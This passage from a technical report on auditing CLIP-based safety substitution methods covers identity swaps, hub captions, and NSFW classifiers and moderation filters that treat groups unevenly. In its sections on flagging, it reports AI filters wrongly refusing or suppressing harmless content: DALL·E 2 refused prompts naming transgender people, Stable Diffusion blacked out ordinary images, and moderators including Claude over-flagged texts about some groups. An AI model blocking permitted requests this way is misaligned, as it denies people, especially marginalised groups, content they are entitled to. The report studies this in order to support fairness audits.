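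In the third row, the female nurse scores 0.275 higher for matching the hospital scene and 0.141 lower on gender, a net lead of 0.134. A swap is therefore more likely when the pool has only poor matches for a group, or when the encoder gives identity little weight compared with the scene.

The unsafe element can also cause a swap, even when the pool contains a good caption. Suppose the encoder associates nudity with women, and adding "nude" to the request for a male nurse moves its gender value from −0.2 to 0.05. The female nurse now scores 0.965 and the male nurse 0.930, so the method selects the female nurse. Sato, Kiyama and colleagues (2026) show in *When Modality Gap Reduction Fails* that the top choice changes when a competitor gains on it by more than its original lead. They derived this condition for image classification with CLIP, but it holds for any change in scores. Here the male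 nurse originally led by 0.137, and adding "nude" moved the scores 0.172 in the female nurse's favor.

Real embeddings mix gender and scene into one similarity score. *Reevaluating the Intra-Modal Misalignment Hypothesis in CLIP* (Herzog and Wang, 2026) examined this kind of mixing with photographs of cats and dogs. CLIP's retrieval of the right animal scored 99.3 out of 100 when the query was text and 87.1 when it was another photograph. Herzog and Wang attribute the gap to ambiguity, because a photograph of a cat on a sofa doesn't indicate whether the cat or the sofa matters. An unsafe caption is similarly ambiguous about whether the person's gender or the scene matters.

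SafeR-CLIP finds matches by comparing captions with captions, but CLIP was trained only to compare captions with images. *Cross the Gap* (2025) argues that this leaves similarities within one kind of data uncalibrated, so two texts with the same meaning could lie close together or far apart. Herzog and Wang reject this argument, showing that an image's similarities to enough different texts also determine its similarities to other images, which means the distances between images can't be arbitrary. Their experiments used images, so it is still unclear how reliably CLIP's caption-to-caption scores reflect who is in a scene.

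### Why nearness can protect identity

There is good reason not to expect many identity swaps. Identity is part of what makes two captions similar, so a nearest-neighbor rule tends to favor candidates that share it. Methods that use a distant target, or one chosen in advance, don't favor a matching person in this way.

The existing evidence supports this argument in general terms but doesn't measure identity. Yousaf and colleagues used the JINA-CLIP encoder to compare the safe and unsafe captions in two datasets. The average similarity was 0.62 for the fixed pairs in ViSU and 0.81 for the lightly edited pairs in NSFWCaps, so the fixed pairs keep less of the original scene. In concept erasure, Bui and colleagues found that replacing a concept with an unrelated one disturbed other concepts about as much as replacing it with an empty prompt.

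The nearest-neighbor rule preserves an identity that a request states, but when a request states none, the rule can remove identities that would otherwise appear. For example, a pool might contain 80 captions about female nurses and 20 about male nurses, all equally good matches apart from gender. For 100 requests that ask for a male nurse, targets assigned without regard to gender would give about 20 men, while the nearest-neighbor rule would give 100. For 100 identical requests that just ask for a nurse, targets assigned without regard to gender would give about 80 women and 20 men, while the nearest-neighbor rule would give 100 women if the encoder associates nurses with women even slightly. An audit needs both kinds of request, because a good result on one is no evidence about the other.

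### From many pairs to a learned tendency

Yousaf and colleagues trained SafeR-CLIP's small add-on matrices, called LoRA adapters, on about 159,000 sets of four items. Every pair adjusts the same adapters. The finished encoder has no table of pairs to look up, and it processes every other text through these adapters too.

Training pulls each unsafe caption toward its match. If the encoder doesn't distinguish between the requests in a group, it gives them all the same embedding, and the best one points in the direction of the sum of their targets (each scaled to length 1). Suppose eight of ten nurse requests have the female nurse as their match and two have the male nurse. The average gender value of the targets is 0.8 × 0.3 − 0.2 × 0.3 = 0.18, so training pulls the requests toward (0.9, 0.18, 0). If all ten have the female nurse, it pulls them toward (0.9, 0.3, 0). The original request had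 a gender value of only 0.2, so training on winner-take-all matches can strengthen the association.

This calculation leaves out the other losses, and a real encoder can distinguish many requests and move each differently. But it explains why a single odd match has little effect, because one male nurse among a thousand female ones barely changes the sum.

Something similar may happen in ordinary CLIP training. *LLM-Guided ANN Index Optimization for Human-Object Interaction Retrieval* (2026) argues that the embedding of a phrase like "a person riding a horse" ends up near the average of all the images that match it. On a benchmark of people interacting with objects, text queries scored 2.32 points higher than queries that used a single example image, as predicted. The experiment involved no unsafe requests, so it is only an analogy for safety training.

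SafeR-CLIP scores 79.5% on NSFWCaps, compared with 3.8% for the original CLIP. Those captions were not in the training data, so the result also shows that the encoder generalizes beyond its training examples. A gender shift could spread in the same way from nurses to paramedics or care workers, but nobody has measured how far.

A search engine adds a second winner-take-all step. If training has moved the nurse requests to (0.9, 0.18, 0), and the engine's collection contains the same two nurses, the engine returns the female nurse every time, even though a fifth of the training targets showed men.

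### Hubs, the neighbors of almost everyone

A few safe captions may also be the nearest neighbors of very many requests. Radovanović, Nanopoulos and Ivanović (2010), in *Hubs in Space*, named this tendency hubness. They generated 10,000 random points and counted how often each was among another point's five nearest neighbors, a count that always averages five. With three dimensions, most counts were fairly close to five. With more dimensions, a few points, called hubs, had very high counts, while others, called antihubs, had counts near zero. The skewness of the counts, which is zero for a symmetric distribution, rose from 0.12 with three dimensions to 1.54 with 20 and 5.45 with 100.

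They found the same pattern in most of the 50 real datasets they examined. For 2,000 movie reviews compared by cosine similarity, using ten nearest neighbors, the skewness was 8.8.

Hubs arise because some points lie closer than others to the average of the data. Such points are closer to everything else on average, and this advantage grows with the number of dimensions. Where the data form clusters, hubs tend to lie near the cluster centers. For cosine similarity, the advantage follows from a line of algebra. If all embeddings have length 1 and m is the average of all the requests, then the average similarity of a candidate x to the requests is

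average of cos(q, x) over all requests q = x · m

A caption that points in the same direction as the average unsafe request has a high average score across unsafe requests. Bland captions such as "a person standing in a room" may be hubs for this reason, though this is a guess.

Sato and colleagues shifted all of CLIP's image embeddings by one fixed vector and all its text embeddings by the opposite vector. The shift gave some image categories this kind of general advantage over others, regardless of the picture. The favored categories tended to gain the most predictions, with an average rank correlation of 0.80 across ten datasets.

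Radovanović and colleagues found almost no hubness when they used cosine similarity on normally distributed points, whose directions are spread evenly. But neural encoders tend to pack their embeddings into a narrow region, as Pan, Wang and colleagues (2025) explain in *Hubness Reduction with Dual Bank Sinkhorn Normalization for Cross-Modal Retrieval*, and this makes hubs more likely.

Several teams have found hubs in CLIP:

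- Chowdhury, Wang and colleagues (2024), in *Nearest Neighbor Normalization Improves Multimodal Retrieval*, used COCO captions to search for photographs. One photograph was the top result for 162 captions, although each photograph has only a few correct ones.
- Lin, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *NeighborRetr*, counted how often each image was among the 15 closest to a caption. Many images almost never appeared, and the most frequent ones were often irrelevant to the caption.
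- Alomari, Atabuzzaman and Thomas (2026), in *TowerBridge*, found that 41% of the wrong photographs that one OpenAI version of CLIP returned for COCO captions were hubs. The median across 21 versions of CLIP was 28%.

These searches all used captions to find photographs, while SafeR-CLIP matches captions with captions. There is no known count of the hubs in its matches, but anyone who recomputes the matches can find the hubs by counting how many unsafe captions share each target.

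### What a skewed hub would do

Suppose a pool of 1,000 photographs is half men and half women. Ten of them are hubs that together receive 40% of the requests in equal shares, and eight of the ten show men. The other 60% of requests are split evenly between photographs of men and women. Men then appear in 0.4 × 0.8 + 0.6 × 0.5 = 62% of the replacements, even though the pool is balanced. With so few hubs, the skew could be due to chance in who those photographs show.

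A hub can also contribute to identity swaps because its general advantage counts toward the "rest" side of the swap condition. It can therefore beat a caption that shows the right person in a less typical scene. A caption about a Nigerian grandmother, by contrast, could be in the pool but never become a replacement because it is an antihub. Counting the people in a pool therefore isn't enough to predict who will appear in the replacements. Captions about groups that are rare in the pool may be at particular risk, since antihubs lie far from other items, but this is an inference that no one has tested on a safety method.

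The closest evidence on hubs and gender comes from Chowdhury and colleagues. They searched photographs of people in 23 occupations, with five men and five women for each, using gender-neutral captions like "the supervisor and their computer". Among CLIP's top six results, the share of men minus the share of women averaged 0.348, or about 67% men. They then corrected for hubs by lowering each photograph's score according to how similar it was to its 16 closest captions in a reference set. The difference fell to 0.072, or about 54% men. The top result also showed the right occupation in 69.6% of cases, up from 56.5%.

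The correction uses no information about gender, and it lowers a given photograph's score by the same amount for every query. Its success suggests that part of the skew came from photographs of men scoring high in general, not only from associations between particular jobs and men. These were ordinary searches with a balanced pool, so the effect may be much larger or smaller for unsafe requests.

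Training can also create new hubs. *SPECS* (2025) reports that fine-tuning CLIP to judge detailed captions made caption embeddings too similar to many images, which worsened retrieval. Safety training might have a similar effect because it pulls many different requests toward a limited set of targets. An auditor of a search engine should therefore recount hubs with the retrained encoder and the engine's own images.

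## Checking whose requests are marked unsafe

A method that replaces unsafe content leaves other content unchanged, so an audit starts by checking whose requests are marked unsafe. Some systems, such as SPOT, classify each request as it arrives. Safe-CLIP and its successors run every request through the encoder without classifying it first, and the labels in their training data determine which content the encoder learns to move.

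The Safe-CLIP team counted every generated caption and image in ViSU as unsafe, and used two image classifiers, NudeNet and Q16, only to test the results. In ShieldCLIP's dataset, ViSUv2, the same classifiers determine which generated images count as unsafe. *UnsafeBench* (2024) lists both among five common image safety classifiers.

### How NudeNet and Q16 decide

Early nudity filters measured what share of an image's pixels looked like skin, which made them sensitive to lighting and skin color, according to *An Art-centric perspective on AI-based content moderation of nudity* (2024). notAI-tech's *NudeNet* instead detects body parts and returns each one with a position and a score. In one of the developer's examples, it returns only an exposed belly (0.80) and a female face (0.79). NudeNet has 18 labels but doesn't classify the image as a whole, so the user has to decide which labels count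 as unsafe and at what score.

Several of NudeNet's labels depend on gender. Faces, exposed breasts and exposed genitals have separate female and male labels, while covered breasts and covered genitals have only female ones. If a developer counts exposed female breasts as unsafe and exposed male breasts as safe, whether a bare chest is flagged depends on the gender NudeNet assigns to it, and a shirtless man mislabeled as female could be flagged. An auditor should ask for the developer's list of unsafe labels and the score threshold.

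Q16 works quite differently. Schramowski, Tauchmann and Kersting (2022), in *Can Machines Help Us Answering Question 16 in Datasheets*, built it on CLIP's image encoder. They began with the embeddings of two sentences, which described an image as being about something positive or something negative. They then adjusted the two embeddings, without changing CLIP itself, until they separated pictures that people had rated as morally good from pictures rated as morally bad. The ratings came from a collection of 2,941 images and 2,716 annotators. Q16 flags an image when

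cos(x, n) > cos(x, p)

where x is the image's embedding, n is the learned negative embedding and p is the learned positive one. The best version was right about 96.3% of the time on rated images held back from training.

Because n and p are fixed, Q16 in effect measures every image along one direction in CLIP's space. If CLIP's associations shift harmless photographs of one group slightly in that direction, Q16 will flag that group more often. Suppose the scores of harmless photographs follow a normal distribution with the same spread for two groups. If the cutoff lies 2 standard deviations above one group's average and 1.5 above the other's, Q16 flags 2.3% of the first group's photographs and 6.7% of the second's, so a shift of half a standard deviation nearly triples the rate of false flags.

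Because Q16 relies on CLIP, a single association in CLIP can also affect both whose requests get flagged and what replaces them. NudeNet doesn't rely on CLIP, because its developers trained it from scratch, but it is more fragile. In UnsafeBench's tests, tiny alterations to images cut NudeNet's average accuracy to 29.3%.

Schramowski and colleagues warned that Q16 may mainly reflect the moral views of the 2,716 annotators. They designed it to help people document a dataset, and advised against removing flagged images automatically. When they ran it on ImageNet, which has 1.3 million labeled photographs, it flagged 40,501, most commonly of gas masks, guillotines and revolvers. Many of these would be harmless in a set of object photographs. ViSUv2 uses Q16's output directly as a training label, and people reviewed only a sample.

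### Error rates by gender, skin tone and age

The most detailed evidence on image classifiers comes from Leu, Nakashima and Garcia (2024), in *Auditing Image-based NSFW Classifiers for Content Filtering*. (NSFW stands for "not safe for work".) They tested three classifiers, none of which was NudeNet or Q16:

- NSFW-CNN is an image network trained on scraped pornography and other pictures.
- CLIP-classifier is a small network that takes CLIP embeddings as its input.
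- CLIP-distance, the safety checker in Stable Diffusion 1.5, flags an image if its CLIP embedding is too similar to any of 17 undisclosed concepts.

The team ran them on about 11,000 photographs of people from Google Conceptual Captions (GCC), a collection gathered automatically from the web, and a similar number from COCO. Annotators had recorded the perceived gender of the people in them. The team treated all the photographs as safe, so every flag counted as an error.

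| Classifier | GCC, women flagged | GCC, men flagged | COCO, women flagged | COCO, men flagged |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| NSFW-CNN | 1.2% | 0.2% | 0.8% | 0.2% |
| CLIP-classifier | 18.5% | 0.7% | 5.1% | 0.8% |
| CLIP-distance | 5.5% | 4.1% | 1.2% | 1.2% |

CLIP-classifier wrongly flagged almost one in five GCC photographs of women. Part of the gap between women and men may reflect differences in clothing or pose, since the photographs were not matched. But most of the flagged women were doing ordinary things like eating or playing sports. The team masked random parts of each image to see which affected the score, and found that CLIP-classifier relied heavily on women's faces. In one photograph it focused on a woman's face although the man beside her was much more exposed. It flagged few men, and many of them had features that people associate with femininity.

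CLIP-distance also uses CLIP, but it showed no meaningful gender gap on COCO. The size of the gap evidently depends on what a developer builds on CLIP, so these results are a reason to test Q16 but can't replace that test.

All three classifiers flagged lighter-skinned people more often than darker-skinned people. CLIP-classifier flagged 8.4% of lighter-skinned people and 1.9% of darker-skinned people in GCC, and 2.4% and 1.2% in COCO. The GCC sample had only 1,048 photographs of darker-skinned people, so 1.9% is 20 pictures, and Leu and colleagues advise caution. They also reported gender and skin tone separately, so the gender gap could explain some of the difference if women made up a larger share of the lighter-skinned group.

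Flagging rates also varied by age. CLIP-classifier flagged 12.3% of GCC photographs of people aged 15 to 29 and 3.5% of those aged 30 to 64. CLIP-distance flagged children at the highest rate, 9.1%, and many of the flagged pictures of children showed babies without clothes or in diapers.

CLIP-classifier remains relevant because developers can still use it to filter training data. According to NVIDIA's *NSFW Classifier* page, the company includes what appears to be the same model in a data-preparation tool. NVIDIA's *image.classifiers.nsfw* page traces the model to LAION, which released CLIP-classifier.

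More recently, *Aesthetics as Structural Harm* (2026) used an NSFW detector to compare generated images of women and men across racial groups, in order to measure how often image generators expose women's skin. A higher rate for women can come from more revealing pictures, a detector that wrongly flags women, or both. An auditor needs people to look at the flagged pictures to tell which.

### When the identity word triggers the filter

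A filter can also react to the name of a group. In *Stereotypes and Smut*, Ungless, Ross and Lauscher (2023) put gender identity terms into ten templates, such as "A ___ person", to make 231 prompts. They ran these through DALL·E mini, DALL·E 2 and Stable Diffusion 1.5, generating four images per prompt.

DALL·E 2 refused several prompts for a portrait of a smiling person stroking a dog on a couch. The refused prompts described the person as "cisgender" (not transgender), "trans" or "transgender". It did not refuse prompts that said only "man", "woman" or "person". Ungless and colleagues suspect that the filter reacted to the combination of "stroking" and a word about transgender status.

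Stable Diffusion returned black squares for harmless prompts such as "Transgender man at a corporate event", and "transgender" was the term most often affected. This filter was reacting to the images rather than the words, since the same prompt could yield three images and one black square. Annotators found nudity in 12% of the images for trans identities across the three generators, significantly more than for prompts that didn't mention transgender status. Even a fair image filter would therefore have blocked images of trans people more often, because the generator sexualized them more often.

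The web data used to train such models is a likely cause. *Multimodal datasets* (2021) reports that searching LAION-400M, a large collection of captioned web images, for "Desi", "Nun" or "Latina" repeatedly returned sexual images.

Language models and text filters show related problems. Proebsting, Anigboro and colleagues (2024), in *Identity-related Speech Suppression in Generative AI Content Moderation*, tested five moderation systems on more than 560,000 texts about nine groups. For systems that return a yes-or-no flag, they calculated

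suppression = share of acceptable texts about the group that the system flags / share of all acceptable texts that it flags

A value of 2 means that the system wrongly flags texts about the group at twice the overall rate. Many values for the worst-affected group in each system were between 2 and 3. Anthropic's Claude, used as a moderator, flagged about 25% of acceptable texts about men in a dataset of mostly film and television plots.

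Plots about men may contain more violence, so that figure doesn't show that the word "man" causes flags. A better test uses a dataset of short phrases that differ only in the identity term, such as "hug gay" and "hug male". The table gives suppression values for the three systems that return flags.

| Group named in the phrase | OpenAI | Llama Guard | Claude |
|---|---|---|---|
| LGBT | 3.59 | 0.89 | 0.70 |
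| Straight | 1.83 | 0.41 | 0.63 |
| Non-white | 0.00 | 1.75 | 0.81 |
| White | 0.00 | 1.15 | 5.15 |
| Men | 0.00 | 0.16 | 1.91 |
| Women | 0.00 | 0.15 | 1.56 |

OpenAI had trained its filter on similar phrases, and Proebsting and colleagues attribute the values near zero to this training. The training didn't work for sexual orientation, where the filter also flagged "straight" more than average. In the wider data, several systems tended to flag texts about both gay and straight people as sexual, texts about disability as self-harm, and texts about non-Christian religions as hateful.

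The worst-affected group differs between systems, and these versions are now old, so an auditor can't apply the values to another filter. *Model-Dependent Moderation* (2025) found the same kind of disagreement on a larger scale, using seven systems to classify more than 1.3 million constructed sentences about 125 groups. Identical content received markedly different scores, especially for some groups. Changing the filter can therefore change whose requests a substitution method replaces.

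### A group of people on a list of harms

Bias can also come from the list that defines what is unsafe. Poppi, Cappelletti and colleagues took the harmful concepts in ViSUv2's captions from CoPro, a dataset of harmful concepts and harmless replacements. They used CLIP embeddings to sort the concepts into 30 clusters and looked for clusters that ViSU's 20 categories didn't cover.

One of these clusters, which the team named "discrimination", contained "transphobia", "homophobia", "biphobia", two derogatory phrases and "LGBTQ+ individuals". Most of these entries describe hostility toward a group, but "LGBTQ+ individuals" is the group itself. CLIP probably placed them together because they share a subject. The group was already on CoPro's list of harms before the clustering.

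The entry matters because Llama 3.1 8B, the language model that writes the concepts into safe captions, is instructed to favor offensive interpretations. If the caption is "two men on a bench" and the concept is "LGBTQ+ individuals", the model might write something hateful or just "a gay couple on a bench".

The same language model then labels the new caption as safe or unsafe. If it labels the caption about the gay couple safe, training preserves the caption's embedding. If it labels the caption unsafe, training pulls the embedding toward that of the original caption, which doesn't mention that the men are a couple. It is unknown whether this has happened. If the team used all 578 concepts equally, each would appear in about 337 of the 195,000 captions, so an auditor with access to the dataset could read every caption written for this concept.

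### How ViSUv2 chooses and labels its unsafe examples

ViSUv2 randomly selects a concept from the 50 closest to a caption. Each of the 50 has a 2% chance of selection, and the other 528 have none, so a small difference in similarity can determine whether a harm is eligible for that caption.

If "terrorist" ranks 45th for "a Muslim man waiting for a train" and 60th for "a Christian man waiting for a train", it is in the top 50 only for the first caption, so only the Muslim man can become a terrorist in the rewritten caption. CLIP's associations may shape the dataset in this way, but this is an inference that no known test has measured. An auditor can test it with just the CLIP weights and the concept list, by ranking the concepts for captions that differ in one identity word and comparing the top 50.

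Gender also affects which model generates the image. Llama predicts whether a caption could lead to an image of a naked man. If so, an uncensored version of the image generator FLUX is used, because the team found that Stable Diffusion XL often struggles with male nudity. Otherwise, a version of Stable Diffusion XL is used. Any difference between nude men and nude women in the training images is therefore confounded with differences between the two generators.

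ViSUv2's labels improve on ViSU's, which count everything generated as unsafe. Both caption and image are unsafe in 52.3% of the generated pairs in ViSUv2, so ViSU's rule would give the other 47.7% wrong supervision. In one pair, the concept "dumb" led to a caption about "perverted players", but the image was an ordinary baseball scene. Training under ViSU's rule would have moved that image away from its original embedding as if it were harmful.

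An image in ViSUv2 counts as unsafe if either NudeNet or Q16 flags it. This keeps the safe set clean but combines the false alarms of both classifiers. If NudeNet wrongly flagged 3% of harmless pictures of women and Q16 wrongly flagged 4%, and their errors were independent, 6.9% of those pictures would be wrongly marked unsafe.

To check the labels, 20 people reviewed 1,000 generated pairs, with three people judging each pair. The majority agreed with the automatic label for 86% of the captions and 81% of the images. The sample contained equal numbers of the four combinations of safe and unsafe captions and images, but the full dataset doesn't, so agreement across the whole dataset may be higher or lower.

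Agreement could also differ between groups in ways these overall figures don't show. If half the images showed women and half showed men, 81% overall could mean 77% agreement for women and 85% for men. Poppi, Cappelletti and colleagues acknowledge that their notion of harm comes from models trained on web data and may marginalize some communities, and that labeling errors may carry over into the encoder.

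### The flag-rate test

The basic test uses harmless prompts that differ only in the identity words. For example, the template "___ cutting a wedding cake" could be filled with "a bride and groom", "two brides" or "two grooms". Each set also needs a version that names no identity, such as "a couple", because even a majority label like "straight" can trigger a filter. The templates should cover everyday situations as well as scenes with some skin, physical contact or conflict, where false flags are more likely. Prompts can also indicate a group indirectly, for example through a name or a headscarf. *Who Speaks Matters* (Malik, Sharma and colleagues) used a similar approach to test hate-speech classifiers, adding explicit and implicit markers of a speaker's ethnicity to otherwise fixed inputs.

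The auditor runs every version through the filter and records the share flagged for each identity. In an invented example with 500 templates, the filter flags 10 prompts about a bride and groom (2%) and 35 about two grooms (7%). The second rate is 3.5 times the first, but Proebsting and colleagues' measure would give only 1.56 for the two grooms, because it divides by the overall rate of 4.5%, which includes the flagged prompts about two grooms. An auditor should therefore report the raw rates alongside any ratio.

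Matching also makes it easier to rule out chance. Suppose 30 templates are flagged only with two grooms and 5 only with a bride and groom. If the identity made no difference, these 35 templates should split about evenly. A split at least as uneven as 30 to 5 would occur by chance about once in 45,000 tests, assuming the templates are independent. If the filter flags none of the 500 prompts for a group, the true flagging rate could still be as high as about 0.6%.

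For a system that checks finished pictures, the auditor generates several images per prompt and has people review the flagged ones. The generator is at fault if those images really are sexual or violent, and the classifier is at fault if they are harmless. The test also needs matched prompts that are clearly unsafe, because a filter can fail a group by missing harmful content about it. Leu et al. and Proebsting et al. measured only false alarms.

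Safe-CLIP, SafeR-CLIP and ShieldCLIP don't flag requests, so the test has to take another form. The auditor can compare each harmless prompt's embedding before and after safety training:

shift = 1 − cos(T₀(t), T(t))

Here t is the prompt, T₀ is the original text encoder and T is the retrained one. If "two grooms cutting a wedding cake" shifts by 0.20 and "a bride and groom cutting a wedding cake" by 0.05, the retrained encoder treats the first more like unsafe content, even though no filter has flagged it. For ShieldCLIP, the auditor can also label the matched captions using Llama 3.1 8B and the team's published labeling prompt, to test whether an identity word alone can change a label from safe to unsafe.

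## Checking the encoder for demographic and cultural associations

The encoder's associations can change which safe candidate ranks first. Researchers have measured such associations since 2016, first in word embeddings and later in CLIP and its successors. Most of their tests compare cosine similarities, as the nearest-neighbor rule does.

### The Word Embedding Association Test

Psychologists use the Implicit Association Test to measure how quickly people pair two concepts. People typically pair pleasant words with flowers faster than with insects. In *Semantics derived automatically from language corpora necessarily contain human biases*, Caliskan-Islam, Bryson and Narayanan (2016) replaced reaction times with cosine similarities to create the Word Embedding Association Test (WEAT).

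The test needs four sets of words. X and Y hold the concepts to compare, such as two groups of occupations. A and B hold the attributes, such as female and male words. For each word w in X or Y, the tester calculates

s(w, A, B) = mean of cos(w, a) over A − mean of cos(w, b) over B

A positive value means that w lies closer to A than to B. The effect size is then

d = (mean of s over X − mean of s over Y) / standard deviation of s over X and Y together

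Here is an invented case, with nurse and librarian as X and pilot and mechanic as Y:

| Word | Average similarity to female words | Average similarity to male words | s |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nurse | 0.30 | 0.22 | 0.08 |
| Librarian | 0.26 | 0.22 | 0.04 |
| Pilot | 0.21 | 0.23 | −0.02 |
| Mechanic | 0.18 | 0.24 | −0.06 |

The averages of s are 0.06 for X and −0.04 for Y, a difference of 0.10. The standard deviation of the four values is about 0.054, so d is about 1.86. By convention, a d of 0.2 is small and 0.8 is large, and the maximum is 2.

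To check whether the difference could be due to chance, the tester regroups the words into X and Y in every possible way and counts how often the difference is at least as large as the original. An effect size of 1.86 from four words is weak evidence, because four words allow only six groupings and even the most extreme result would turn up by chance one time in six.

Caliskan-Islam and colleagues ran the test on embeddings that another team had trained on 840 billion words and symbols of web text. Flowers were more closely associated with pleasant words than insects were, with an effect size of 1.50. The effect size was 1.41 for European American names being more closely associated with pleasant words than African American names, and 1.81 for men's names being closer to careers and women's to family. Across 50 occupations, the strength of each word's association with women correlated at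 0.90 with the share of women in that job in US labor statistics. Even when an association is a fairly accurate statistic, a winner-take-all rule can select a woman for every nurse because the word "nurse" is closer to women than to men.

Dividing by the standard deviation makes results comparable between models, but it hides the size of the difference in similarity. Auditors need to know that size because the difference helps a caption about a woman overtake one about a man. If every value of s in the table were ten times smaller, the difference would shrink from 0.10 to 0.01, but d would still be 1.86.

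### The same test with photographs

Steed and Caliskan (2020), in *Image Representations Learned With Unsupervised Pre-Training Contain Human-like Biases*, applied the same formula to photographs instead of words. They tested two image encoders, iGPT and SimCLRv2, trained on ImageNet without captions or labels. Eight of 15 associations that psychologists had documented in people appeared in at least one encoder. Both encoders placed men closer to careers and women closer to family (0.62 and 0.74), and White people closer to tools and Black people closer to weapons.

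Steed and Caliskan checked for false alarms by shuffling the flower and insect test into 1,000 random groupings. About 1.2% of these passed the 1% significance threshold, close to the rate expected by chance. Missed biases are the larger worry, because some photograph sets were tiny. The disability test used only four photographs per group, and Steed and Caliskan suspect that small samples explain most of the null results.

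### What researchers found in the original CLIP

The best-known early test of CLIP is *Evaluating CLIP* (Agarwal, Krueger and colleagues, 2021), by a team mostly at OpenAI. The team had CLIP label 10,000 portraits from FairFace, a collection balanced across ethnic groups. CLIP chose from 21 labels: 14 pairing one of seven ethnic groups with one of two genders, four non-human labels such as "gorilla", and three crime labels such as "thief". It gave a non-human label to 14.4% of the Black people and to no more than 7.6% of any other group. It gave a crime label to 16.5% of men and 9.8% of women.

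CLIP labels a picture by choosing the text with the most similar embedding, so this was a nearest-neighbor test with a pool of 21 candidates. Changing the pool changed the results substantially, even with the same encoder and photographs. CLIP gave 29.5% of the people aged 10 to 19 a crime or non-human label, and adding the single label "child" reduced this to 14.7%.

Newer models seem to have largely stopped assigning non-human labels to people. *DataComp* (2023), a project that compares ways of selecting training data, repeated the test on its own CLIP models and found no group with a rate of non-human labels above 0.1%. But some of these models misclassified gender unevenly, labeling 20.7% of Black men and 19.3% of East Asian men as women. In a search engine that accepts pictures as queries, such an error could match an unsafe photograph of a Black man to a safe caption about a woman.

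In *Markedness in Visual Semantic AI*, Wolfe and Caliskan (2022) had CLIP match photographs of people to either the neutral caption "a photo of a person" or a label naming an ethnic group. CLIP matched the neutral caption to 47.9% of White people, but to 5.0% or less of Black, East Asian, Southeast Asian, Indian and Latino people. This doesn't necessarily mean that a neutral caption is closer to photographs of White people than to photographs of others, because the test compared labels for a given photograph, not photographs for a given label. The result may instead reflect a weak response to the word "White".

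In a companion paper, *American == White in Multimodal Language-and-Image AI* (2022), the same two researchers used portraits of people who had stated their own ethnicity. CLIP and two similar models associated portraits of White people more closely with in-group words such as "we" than portraits of Asian people, with effect sizes above 0.4. When asked whether the person in a portrait was American, BLIP, one of these models, answered yes for 97% of the White people, 68% of the Black people, 61% of the Latino people and 3% of the Asian people.

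Their last experiment is the closest to safety training. They gave an image generator a portrait and adjusted the picture step by step to bring its CLIP embedding closer to that of the text "an American person". For portraits of Black people, the skin on the forehead became 35% brighter, even though the text doesn't mention skin color. Safety training changes the encoder instead of the picture, so this is only an analogy for the side effects a redirection loss could have.

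Wolfe, Yang and colleagues (2022), in *Contrastive Language-Vision AI Models Pretrained on Web-Scraped Multimodal Data Exhibit Sexual Objectification*, tested nine CLIP-type models and found that they associate women and girls with sexual content and dissociate partly clothed women from human traits such as emotions. This may be the most troublesome of the early findings for substitution, because nudity is one of the main things these safety methods remove and the association would therefore be active in a large share of requests.

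### Tracing associations to the training data

In *Intrinsic Bias is Predicted by Pretraining Data and Correlates with Downstream Performance*, Ghate, Slaughter and colleagues (2025) compared 131 CLIP models with 55 architectures and 26 training sets. They ran 26 tests on each model to measure whether its embeddings associate one group with pleasantness more strongly than another group. The choice of training data predicted the strength of these associations, while architecture and number of parameters had no significant influence.

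Compared with models trained on CC12M, a dataset whose makers replaced personal names with the word "person", effect sizes were higher by 0.33 for models trained on the LAION datasets, 0.35 for OpenAI's data and 0.61 for DFN, a dataset for which a neural network selected the image-text pairs. This filtering is meant to improve accuracy, and DFN models are accurate, so a developer who picks an encoder for its benchmark scores may also pick a more biased one. However, only some of the tests concern people. The link between bias and accuracy was strongest in the others, which compare flowers with insects or instruments with weapons.

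Researchers disagree about the effect of dataset size. *On Hate Scaling Laws For Data-Swamps* (2023) compared models trained on 400 million and about 2 billion LAION pairs by scoring 597 portraits against eight labels. With the larger dataset, ImageNet accuracy rose by 1.5%, but the average score of Black men for the label "criminal" rose from 0.22 to 0.65. Ghate, Slaughter and colleagues found no significant effect of size across their 131 models. These results could both hold if the larger LAION set also differed in content, because comparing two datasets can't separate the effect of content from the effect of size.

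The jump from 0.22 to 0.65 also makes the underlying change in the embeddings look larger than it is. CLIP-style classifiers typically multiply similarities by about 100 before converting them into scores that add up to 1. For a single picture, a change of about 0.02 in cosine similarity would therefore be enough to produce that jump. Nearest-neighbor choices can depend on differences just as small.

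*Person-Centric Annotations of LAION-400M* (Girrbach, Alaniz and colleagues, 2025) provides the most direct evidence about training data. The researchers used a model to find people across the whole dataset, then trained classifiers to label the perceived gender and ethnicity of about 200 million of them. On a sample of 648 images, the ethnicity classifier agreed with human annotators almost as well as the annotators agreed with each other (0.638 against 0.654, where 1 is perfect agreement). The classifiers labeled about 42% of the people as men and 35% as women. They labeled about 28% as white, four times as many as the next group, and found no clear sign of ethnicity for more than half.

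The team then looked at pictures whose captions contained any of 63 crime-related words. Men appeared in them 57% more often than expected from their share of the dataset. The table shows the figures for ethnic groups next to the rates at which CLIP assigned crime labels in Agarwal and colleagues' test.

| Perceived group | Over- or underrepresentation with crime words in LAION-400M | Portraits that CLIP gave a crime label |
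|---|---|---|
| Middle Eastern | +206% | 19.7% |
| Black | +51% | 16.4% |
| Southeast Asian | +20% | 4.4% |
| Latino | +19% | 10.8% |
| South Asian or Indian | +13% | 24.4% |
| White | −22% | 24.9% |
| East Asian | −22% | 1.3% |

Girrbach and colleagues write that their counts confirm the earlier findings, but the two columns don't match for ethnicity. White people are underrepresented in the crime captions but have the highest rate of crime labels. This may be partly because OpenAI's CLIP learned from different data, and partly because the labels compete with each other. If CLIP matches White faces only weakly to the label "White", as the markedness result suggests, a crime label can win with a lower score. An auditor therefore shouldn't assume that either column's ranking of groups will hold for replacements.

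The link between the training data and the model is much stronger for gender. The team took 2,261 social categories, such as "sailor" and "homeowner". For each one, they calculated the share of women in LAION-400M pictures with that word in the caption, leaving out pictures that show both men and women. They then measured how much closer a CLIP model trained on this dataset placed the word to photographs of women than to photographs of men. The two measures correlated at 0.75 to 0.84, depending on the photographs used in the test. Two versions of Stable Diffusion gave a similar result.

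Girrbach and colleagues say that 60 to 70% of gender bias can be predicted from the data. More exactly, a linear fit explains 57 to 71% of the variation in bias between categories. This percentage would be the same if the model also leaned toward men equally in every category, and Chowdhury and colleagues' correction for hubs suggests that part of CLIP's male skew is general in this way. The results for ethnicity were inconclusive because too few of the categories occurred with people who aren't White.

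Nobody outside OpenAI can repeat this analysis for the CLIP model that SafeR-CLIP starts from, because the company hasn't released the model's training data. An auditor can still use the LAION counts to choose which occupations and roles to test first.

### Newer encoders

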